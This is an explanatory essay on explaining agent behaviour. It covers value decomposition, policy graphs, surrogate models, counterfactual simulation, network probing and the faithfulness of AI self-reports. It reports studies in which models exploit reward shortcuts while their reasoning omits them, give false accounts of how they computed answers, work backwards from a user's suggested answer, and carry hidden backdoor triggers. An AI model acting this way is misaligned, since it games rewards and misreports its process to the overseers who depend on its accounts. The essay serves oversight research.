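Many agents write nothing that would help a supervisor find out what their actions depend on. A robot controller outputs motor commands, and a language model with its reasoning switched off calls tools without writing anything first. Someone else then has to explain the behaviour from the numbers the agent uses to compare actions, records of what it did, reruns in which something has been changed, or the activations inside its network. Most of these methods come from research on games and simulators, where researchers can easily record the whole state and repeat a run.

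### Breaking down the value of an action

Some agents trained by reinforcement learning compare actions by their action value, Q(s, a). This is the total reward the agent predicts if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, with rewards far in the future usually counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The values alone make a poor explanation, since someone who knows that left scored 3 and right scored 1 still doesn't know what was good about going left.

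Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues described in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), splits the value by the source of the reward. The designer writes the reward as a sum of components, such as reaching a goal, avoiding danger and saving fuel. The agent learns a separate value Q_c for each component c and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

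This works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. But every component must predict rewards under the same policy, the one that maximises the total. If the danger component's prediction were based on a policy that only avoided danger from then on, it would be too optimistic, and the predictions would no longer add up to the value of the agent's actual behaviour.

Here is an invented example, in which an agent reaches a fork:

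| Component | Left | Right | Left minus right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Danger | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Fuel | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The agent goes left because the 5 points it saves on danger outweigh the 3 it loses on the goal. Fuel lowers both totals but doesn't affect the choice. The table also shows that the agent would go right if that action's danger score were above −4. When there are many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which here is danger alone.

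If the agent picks the highest total, this explanation uses the numbers that determined the choice. But it doesn't explain how the network arrived at the −6. The network may have learned to predict danger from the colour of the floor. The designer also chose the components, so if nobody gave the agent a separate reward for following the rules, the table will have no row for rules.

The method doesn't transfer easily to language-model agents. Policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and the trained agent usually doesn't use value estimates when it acts. A developer could train another network afterwards to predict, for example, how a refund affects customer satisfaction and compliance. Those predictions might be accurate, and they would help to justify the refund, but they wouldn't explain it, because the agent would have issued the refund without them.

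Values can also help someone decide which parts of a long run to watch. In *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), Dan Amir and Ofra Amir define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

At the fork above, this difference is 3 − 1 = 2. The algorithm picks the most important states and shows each in a short clip with the steps around it. A variant avoids choosing scenes that look too similar.

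A summary like this leaves out routine behaviour, and it shows what the agent did at critical moments without giving a reason. A very bad action can also raise a state's importance even if nobody would take it. A state with action values of 10, 9.9 and −40 has an importance of 50, even though the realistic choice is between two actions of almost equal value. A more serious problem for an auditor is that the values are the agent's own estimates. An agent that has never learned that a situation is dangerous will give similar values to all its actions in it, so the situation will be left out of the summary. Step 4 of the kettle trace, the refund without a photo, would be missing from the highlights if the agent expected about the same reward whatever it did.

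### Explanations learned from human commentary

An early method for explaining a wordless agent's actions used remarks from people. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The players matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers then wrote a grammar that could generate many similar sentences, with rules for when each kind of remark fits. They trained a translation network to turn a state, an action and the resulting state into one of these sentences.

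On examples held back from training, the network produced the kind of sentence that the grammar's rule called for in that situation between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. The agent's values are not part of the input, so any agent that made the same move in the same place would get the same sentence. Ehsan and colleagues call the output rationalisation and accept that it need not reflect how the agent decided.

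They also showed 53 people videos of three robots that behaved identically. One rationalised its moves in this way, another only announced them, and the third displayed numbers. People found the rationalising robot the most satisfying, and one participant said it felt like a friend. Since only the wording differed, the rankings measure how people reacted to it. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the agents better.

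Such sentences can still give someone working beside a robot a quick idea of what matters in the scene. "I'm waiting for a gap in the traffic" directs the person's attention to the traffic, and they can check whether there is a gap. The sentence can be a decent justification even if it has nothing to do with what caused the robot to wait.

A rationaliser could mislead an auditor. If it were trained on the remarks of human refund clerks, it would probably attach "The kettle arrived broken, so I refunded it" to step 4 whether the agent had applied the rules, responded to any report of damage or simply refunded after every policy lookup. The auditor wants to know which of these the agent did. The text would be most misleading when the agent had the worst reason, because it would be modelled on clerks who had better ones.

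### Policy graphs

A more disciplined approach is to count what the agent does. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) study agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup. They describe each state with a few facts, such as what the cook is holding, whether the soup is ready and which move leads towards the nearest onion. From 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps, they estimate P(s′, a | s), the probability that an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′. The states and these probabilities form a policy graph.

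Earlier policy graphs could explain a move by listing the conditions under which the agent usually makes it. This version adds goals, which a person has to propose. A "desire" is a set of states together with an action, such as pressing the interact button at the serving counter while holding soup. The "intention" I_d(s) is the probability that an agent in state s will fulfil desire d. The algorithm computes it by adding up the probabilities of all the paths from s that fulfil d.

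The same calculation would work for the refund agent. Suppose a company has thousands of the agent's traces, and that in the state "policy read, damage reported, no photo" the agent refunds immediately 82% of the time. In another 10% of cases it asks for a photo, and 60% of those requests end in a refund. The intention to refund in that state is then 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.88.

The user sets a threshold, and only values above it count as intentions. The interpretability score is the share of the time for which the agent has at least one intention. The reliability score is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the graph assigns it one. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

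With the threshold at 0.5, the best result came from a kitchen where a counter separated the two cooks. One agent there had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% probability. In a simpler kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only 15% of the time, because they spent most of the game apparently idle. An agent that moved at random also scored well on reliability, but only because in a few rare states almost any series of moves fulfils a desire. High reliability therefore means little if the intentions cover very little of the agent's behaviour.

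"Intention" here means a forecast about behaviour, which is much closer to Dennett's intentional stance than to Davidson's pairing of belief and desire. The graph would give the same 0.88 for an agent that read the rules and one that ignored them, if both had produced the same records.

Policy graphs seem most useful for finding unusual stretches of a run. In one game, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup, and its partner kept passing onions over the counter instead of the plate the agent needed. Later, the agent stood by the serving counter with soup in hand and kept fiddling with an onion in front of it. That state appeared in none of the 1,500 recorded episodes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect the agent had learned to keep that counter clear.

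How closely the graph matches the agent depends heavily on which facts describe the states. One check is to play the game by sampling actions from the graph's probabilities, then compare the score with the agent's. In the kitchen with the counter, the agent trained to work with a human-like partner scored 107.99 on average with that partner. When the state description left out the partner's position, as two did, the graph's score differed from the agent's by 107.99, so the graph had not captured the agent's play. With the two descriptions that included it, the differences were 0.61 and 8.61. All four descriptions did about equally well on interpretability and reliability, so a graph can produce confident intentions even when it copies the agent badly.

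Averages over a whole graph can also hide important states. In a toy example, an agent earns a reward for moving up at a green light and a penalty for moving up at a red one, and the light is green only 5% of the time. Merging yellow with green in the graph leaves less uncertainty about the agent's actions, on average, than merging yellow with red. But the graph then no longer distinguishes green from yellow, and the reward depends on that distinction.

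### Surrogates that a language model puts into words

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate the agent and use it as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original. No person has to propose goals. During training, the tree acts, the agent's choices in the states the tree reaches become new training examples, and the process repeats. This requires being able to run the agent in new states, so existing traces alone aren't enough.

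The explanation of an action starts with the path through the decision tree from the root to the leaf that specifies the action. This path is a list of tests, such as "room 3 is unexplored". A language model receives the path, a description of the task and some worked examples, and writes the explanation. The path is meant to keep the model from inventing reasons for the action.

The main test was a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room first, and others removed rubble as soon as they found it. Sometimes both strategies lead to the same next move. In these ambiguous cases, GPT-4 correctly named the strategy of agents that explored first 90% of the time when it had the path. It was right 0% of the time when it had only samples of the agent's states and actions, or no information about its behaviour,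 because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue someone. It sometimes invented more facts with the samples than with no behavioural information.

The 0% result is a reason to be wary of pasting a trace into a language model and asking why the agent acted. The model defaulted to what a sensible agent would do, and a few recorded steps didn't change that. A model's explanation of the kettle trace would probably treat reading the refund policy as evidence that the agent was following it.

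The 90% figure represents 18 of 20 cases, graded by hand, and covers only the agent's general strategy. GPT-4 identified the agent's specific goal in 35% of the same cases. The agents followed hand-written strategies, which gave Zhang and colleagues true answers to check against but probably made the agents easy for a tree to copy. A path also covers only one decision. When a rubble-clearing agent was about to achieve its current goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in only 40% of cases when given the explanation, against 75% when given samples of behaviour.

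In a study with 29 participants, the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about four times as high with these explanations as with none. Participants did not prefer them to explanations based on samples of behaviour, even though those led to much worse predictions. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had liked it anyway, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Any checks on a surrogate's explanation therefore have to happen before it reaches the reader.

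The deeper objection is that a surrogate can choose the same actions for different reasons. Suppose that in every refund trace a company has stored, the customer reported damage and the agent looked up the policy. A tree that tests for damage fits these records perfectly, and so does a tree that tests for a policy lookup. The training algorithm will pick one of them, perhaps because of the order of the columns, and the language model will describe it as confidently as it would have described the other. Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanation is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual process, but reply that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, as when people explain what a pet is doing.

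That is a fair defence when the user wants to predict ordinary behaviour. It fails when the user wants to know what the agent will do in cases unlike those in the records, as the supervisor usually does. The company could collect cases for which the candidate explanations predict different outcomes, such as those of customers who simply changed their minds. The tree also needs structured inputs, so somebody would have to turn the agent's text into features such as "photo attached". If politeness triggers refunds but nobody has made a feature for it, the tree will have to use other features instead.

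### Rerunning the scene with something changed

A simulator can create the missing cases. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that does this for simulated cars. A user asks a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" A language model then investigates for up to ten rounds. In each round it can remove or add a vehicle, make a vehicle act differently at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The simulator runs the altered scene, and the model updates its explanation.

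The approach builds on a theory of how people select causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, both the drinking and the tree were necessary for the crash. But across similar situations, crashes correlate much more strongly with drunkenness than with the presence of that tree, so people blame the drinking.

In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. Given only a description of the scene, GPT-4.1 got the cause backwards, explaining that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space. After the simulations, all five language models in the study attributed the lane change to vehicle 1 getting in the way. DeepSeek-V3 could cite as evidence that vehicle 0 had to slow down when it stayed in its lane, and had no need to change lanes when vehicle 1 didn't merge.

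Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged each explanation against an expert's and then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table gives the scores without and with AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
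| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. So the explanations that the language models wrote without simulations helped it very little, and Llama's explanations made its predictions of the next action much worse.

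The gains from AXIS are less certain than they look. The accuracies are consistent with 22 questions per model, which would make GPT-4.1's improvement from 0.59 to 0.73 a change from 13 correct answers to 16. GPT-4.1's correctness score rose by 0.23, but the standard errors for correctness are around 0.3. The scoring also favoured AXIS, which produced an explanation in every round and was compared using the one the judge had rated best, while the language model alone had a single attempt. All five models improved on correctness, which is some evidence of a real gain, but some of that improvement may come from picking the best of several attempts.

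In two scenarios, another vehicle behaved irrationally, but the language models mostly ignored this and never tried forcing a vehicle to break the rules of the road. In three others, a building or another obstacle hid a vehicle, and the language models either missed it or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. A simulator can only test the possibilities it is given, and the language models' questions reflected the assumption that everyone is behaving sensibly, which also misled GPT-4 about the rescue agents.

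AXIS in effect automates the counterfactual test for reasons and applies it to whole runs. Like that test, it must be applied to the real agent. These experiments met that requirement because the simulator ran the same planning algorithms that had driven the vehicles. If a simulator only approximates the agent, the answers are about the approximation, and the objection to surrogates applies again. The vehicles also chose their routes by explicit search, so they were known to compare options. Nobody yet knows how well the method would work on a learned policy.

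Tool-using agents may be well suited to counterfactual tests, which rerun a decision under changed conditions. τ-bench already simulates a shop's database and its customers. An investigator could return the refund agent to step 4, delete the exception for damage or make the customer change their mind, and run the agent many times to allow for randomness.

If the causes are already known, no reruns are necessary. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) starts from a causal graph and traces an outcome back through it. For an elderly patient called Hans, the answer to "Why is Hans's mobility poor?" is that his health is bad, mostly because of his age, although his nutrition is good. The explanation uses "because" for causes that contributed to the outcome and "although" for those that counteracted it. The paper extends the method to events over time and to players in a video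 game. This form of answer would suit step 4 well ("because the customer reported damage, although there was no photo"), but an overseer of a newly trained agent doesn't have the causal graph it requires.

### Plans inside a network that nobody built to plan

One agent might have a stored response for each type of situation, while another works out the consequences of its options. If they behave alike in every test, researchers have to look at their networks to tell the agents apart.

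The most detailed example so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network still played as if it were planning, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

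Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of this kind. They reasoned that a plan would specify, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They then trained linear probes to predict these facts from the network's activations at each square. The probes did much better than ones trained on the picture of the board alone.

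Together, the readings form routes across the board. The routes extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network computes. The network can also replace a route that turns out to be bad.

The team altered the routes to test whether the agent uses them, since the evidence so far doesn't prove it. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They edited the activations at a few squares so that the squares on the short route read as "never used" and the start of the long route read as "used". In most cases the network filled in the rest of the longer route, and the agent followed it. Edits based on untrained probes had this effect much less often.

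The edit changed the agent's behaviour in the way the representation's content predicts. This is the kind of evidence for a Davidsonian reason that was missing in step 4. It also means that the plan comes before the moves and affects them, which is much of what deliberation requires.

Model-free training is a leading way to produce reactive agents, but the Sokoban network shows that an agent's training method doesn't determine whether it plans. If planning earns more reward than reacting, reinforcement can strengthen the computation that does the planning, even if no one designed it.

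Sokoban is a favourable case, though. The network runs several rounds of computation before each move, which it can use to improve a plan. Its activations are also laid out in a grid like the board, so the researchers knew where to look, but a plan for handling a customer's complaint has no such layout.

A purely behavioural explanation can miss why an agent acts as it does. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) noticed that their agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle. When they gave it extra time to compute before moving, much of the circling disappeared. The agent seems to have been using up moves to gain computing time. A policy graph would show no intention behind these steps, and a rationaliser trained on human players would presumably output a made-up one.

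### Concepts inside language models

Researchers have also found planning in a network trained to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before beginning the second line, the model represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a different word, it often wrote a line that led up to that word. Like the Sokoban edits, these changes affected the steps along the way as well as the end point, which here meant the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

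To find these representations, the researchers first replaced parts of the network with a more readable imitation. This imitation is also a surrogate, so it could match the network's outputs while computing them differently. The researchers therefore tested their conclusions by making changes in the original model. Readable models, whether decision trees or imitations of a network's layers, are a good source of hypotheses about what to change.

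The 2026 findings about tool-using agents are narrower. The switch for tool calls that Gong and colleagues found doesn't reveal a plan that covers several calls. The signal for unnecessary calls in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* is closer to a judgement about the task, and a monitor could use it to block those calls. The signal only has to be accurate for that purpose, but it can't explain the agent's behaviour unless it, or whatever it stands for, affected that behaviour.

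Someone could easily build a probe that detects the missing photo at step 4, because the customer's messages are in the context and a large network probably keeps track of what they contain. If the probe were right 99% of the time, that would show only that the information was available inside the network when the agent issued the refund. The agent might still have ignored it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical information from a language model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

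The remedy is to change the representation of the missing photo and see whether the refund changes. However, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found that an edit can produce the expected behaviour by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The result then doesn't show what caused the original behaviour. A large edit can also push the activations into a range that never occurs in real runs, where the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally works.

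An investigator can guard against both problems by editing in two directions. Erasing the representation that the photo is missing should make the agent refund more readily when it would otherwise ask for a photo. Adding that representation when the customer did send a photo should make the agent request one it already has. Random edits of the same size should have neither effect, and edits to the text itself should have matching effects. If editing the activations changes what the agent does but deleting the customer's photo from the context never does, the activation edit is probably affecting something the agent doesn't normally use to decide.

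## How far can an agent's own account of its actions be trusted?

Any overseer can ask an agent why it did something, though few can edit its activations. A language model will nearly always give a plausible answer, whether or not it is true. Psychologists faced the same problem with people decades ago, and the controls they devised are well suited to AI.

### Explanations people give for their choices

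Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

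In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made a student more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenter suggested that the pairs had played a part, about a third agreed, but even these admissions look like guesses, because for some target words nobody credited the cue, and for others far more people credited it than it had probably influenced.

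Such answers probably come from a general theory about what makes people act as they do, rather than from a memory of how they made the choice. In several of the experiments, control groups who had only read a description of the set-up predicted what would influence the participants or themselves. Their predictions closely resembled the participants' mistaken reports, so having made the choices gave the participants no detectable advantage. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people apply such a theory whenever they explain a choice.

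Such theories are often right. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed is probably correct, but a passenger could have said the same. An account is evidence of special access only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in these studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pair was also at most one cause among several, so a student who mentioned her mother's detergent may have named a more important one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. That seems reasonable, since a shopper could know that she chose a pair because it seemed the sheerest without knowing that its position made it seem so.

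Split-brain patients provide a cleaner test. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to treat epilepsy, so an experimenter can control what each half sees. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a patient whose right hemisphere saw a snowstorm while his left hemisphere saw a bird's foot. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. Only the left hemisphere could speak, and it had not seen the snow. When asked about the shovel, the patient immediately said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes a similar test in which a patient's right hemisphere read the command "stand up". He stood, and explained that he needed to stretch. These patients are few and their brains are unusual, but they show that a system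 can give a fluent reason for an action without access to its cause.

Healthy people do something similar. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when including those who mentioned it only afterwards.

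Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Some explanations fitted only the wrong photograph, so the person must have made them up on the spot. A few fitted only the original one. Raters who didn't know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between reasons for real and swapped choices. A listener therefore can't recognise a true account by how detailed or confident it sounds, though this finding doesn't prove that people also invent the reasons for their real choices.

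An investigator could easily play this trick on the refund agent by replacing the refund at step 4 of the kettle trace with a request for a photo, then asking the agent why it made the request. If the agent defends the request as readily as it defends the refund, its defence of the refund is very weak evidence of why it gave one. This result would be less surprising than it was in people, because the trace may be the agent's only lasting record of the run.

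### When people's reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people gave inaccurate reports because they were asked for information they had never attended to. In their model, what a person attends to enters short-term memory, and she can report it while it is there. If asked about anything else, she has to infer the answer.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head has to hold intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 × 45, and can say them aloud. When she adds 3 and 4, she has no steps to report because she retrieves 7 from memory. Practice turns tasks like the multiplication into tasks like the addition. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes the program faster but hides its intermediate results. In one experiment they cite, most people who had learned a list of word pairs could name the linking words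 that had helped them, but people reported fewer links after ten extra rounds of practice.

The timing and wording of the question matter too. People who think aloud during a task report what they are attending to, and those who report straight afterwards can still draw on short-term memory. A general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", encourages people to theorise. Leading questions are weak because someone can answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything. An overseer therefore learns more from "What happened at step 4?" than from "Did you check the exception for damage?"

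The two papers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people might report accurately if someone told them beforehand to watch their own thinking and then interrupted them mid-task. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often have to guess at their motives afterwards. The point about practice complicates the debate for trained agents, because an agent, unlike Anderson's clerk, may never have gone through the steps one at a time.

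### A language model's false account of its arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues, whose *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes the planned rhymes, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network splits the problem between two routes that run in parallel:

- **Rough size:** features that respond to the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
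- **Last digit:** features that respond to the final digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Neither route gives the answer alone. Together they do, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model to add the numbers again, answering in one word, and to explain how it got the result. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before, with no step in which the model carries a 1.

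There is good evidence that the table-entry feature does what its label suggests. It is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model in effect adds 36 to 59 and predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

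Lindsey and colleagues say the model gave a false account because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably came from people who had learned to carry at school. It learned to add through whatever changes to the network improved its predictions, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. The account is also what an outsider would have guessed, so it fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson's participants failed. Ericsson and Simon had used adding two digits as their example of a step that people can't report because they recall the answer. A person might admit that she just knows what 6 plus 9 is, but the model described a procedure it hadn't used.

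The model's account is still a good justification, because carrying the 1 does give 95 and a user could check the sum that way. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a method as well as a question about causes. The example is also a single case from a model released in 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The case proves that a fluent account can be false, but we can't estimate from it how often that happens.

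### Testing written reasoning with hints

The model in the addition example explained itself after answering. Reasoning models write first, which gives the text a chance to affect the answer. Researchers call such text faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the behaviour. They usually can't observe this directly, so they introduce a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
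2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how often the chain of thought admits that the hint played a part.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where an unintended shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

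Some switches happen by chance, and the scoring has to allow for that. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and switches to the hinted option on 20 of them and to one of the two other wrong options on 6. Chance would account for about 3 of the switches to the hinted option, so about 17 are due to the hint. If the model's reasoning mentions using the hint in 5 cases, the rate of disclosure is 5/17, or 29%, instead of 5/20, or 25%. Chen and colleagues make a similar correction.

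Other work is somewhat more encouraging about reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models that don't reason first. However, the comparison used only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead of using hints, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and defending it with different arguments. It also finds that reasoning models are more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* also reports evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The 25% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a refund agent, especially as the models Chen and colleagues tested are well over a year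 old.

It matters which text an agent's overseer reads, because the agent's private reasoning might mention an influence that its message to the customer leaves out. *Lie to Me* reports one team's finding that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the output it shows to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same kind of gap in open-weight models.

All these tests use questions with a single answer, whereas an agent makes a series of decisions, and a hint could come from any tool. An investigator could adapt the test to the kettle case by adding a line to the order record saying that the customer is a frequent buyer, which is irrelevant under the refund rules. Suppose the agent refunds in 40 of 100 runs without the line and 80 of 100 with it. About 40 of the 80 refunds then depend on the line, or more if the line also stopped the agent from refunding in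 some runs. If the agent's reasoning mentions the line in only 10 of the 80 refunds, it must omit the line in at least about 30 of the refunds that depended on it, though the investigator can't tell which ones.

A failed hint test shows that the model's reasoning left out a cause, but the rest of the reasoning may still be true. The model may have narrowed the options to two in the way the reasoning describes, then used the hint to choose between them. A passed test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. Reasoning that acknowledges a professor's opinion may still leave out the effect of the order of the options. It may also mention the opinion out of habit when the opinion made no difference. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a more general objection, that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another,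 not how the model works inside.

In one case, Lindsey and colleagues could compare a model's written working with its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The model's internal circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8. Because the 0.8 came before the answer, someone who read only the text would take it for a step towards that answer.

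### When a model's account of itself is right

Other experiments suggest that models know more about themselves than the addition example implies. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues took two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and trained them further to make choices between things like condos, loans and holidays. The choices followed preferences that the researchers had generated at random. Here is how one such preference could work, with invented numbers:

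| | Natural light | Quiet | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Score with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condo A | 9 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Condo B | 3 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

A model trained on the first set of weights chooses B, whereas one that gives both qualities equal weight chooses A. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how much each quality mattered to their decisions, and the answers accurately reflected the weights they had learned. Further training in explaining their decisions made these answers more accurate, even for decisions that the earlier training had not covered.

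The weights were random, so general knowledge about home buyers would not have been enough to give these answers. The explanation Nisbett and Wilson gave for their participants' reports therefore cannot apply here.

Betley, Bao and colleagues tested broader tendencies in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) by training models on examples of a behaviour without ever describing it. Models that had learned to choose risky gambles described themselves as fond of risk, and models that had learned to write insecure code described their code as insecure, even though the prompt contained no examples from which to infer this. Some models had a backdoor, meaning they showed the behaviour only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't name the trigger. An auditor who suspects that policy lookups set off refunds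 needs to know the trigger, so a model's description of itself may leave out the information the auditor needs most.

A model might also describe itself correctly by reasoning as an outside observer would. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran a test similar to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models on the same data about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the others did. When the researchers changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. They take this as evidence of privileged access, though they found the advantage only on fairly simple tasks.

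Still, a model can predict what it would do without access to the reasons, much as a shopper might know that she always takes the pair on the right but not why. The model might work through the hypothetical case internally and report the result. The weights in *Self-Interpretability* come closer to reasons, because they specify how much each consideration counts. But they describe how the model generally decides, and a particular choice may have had some other cause.

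Testing whether a model has access to the cause of a particular output requires changing something that a reader of the transcript could not see. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's network and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This looks like real access, since a reader of the transcript could only have guessed the concept. But it is far too unreliable to use for auditing refunds.

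### What each kind of self-account is worth

An agent's account is most valuable when it contains reasoning the model needed to do the task. Suppose a refund agent has to split a payment between two cards and a voucher, and gets the amounts wrong unless it writes out the sums. An investigator can change one of the written figures and see whether the final amounts change to match. If they do, the agent used the written sums to reach those amounts. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When they made hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed it doing so.

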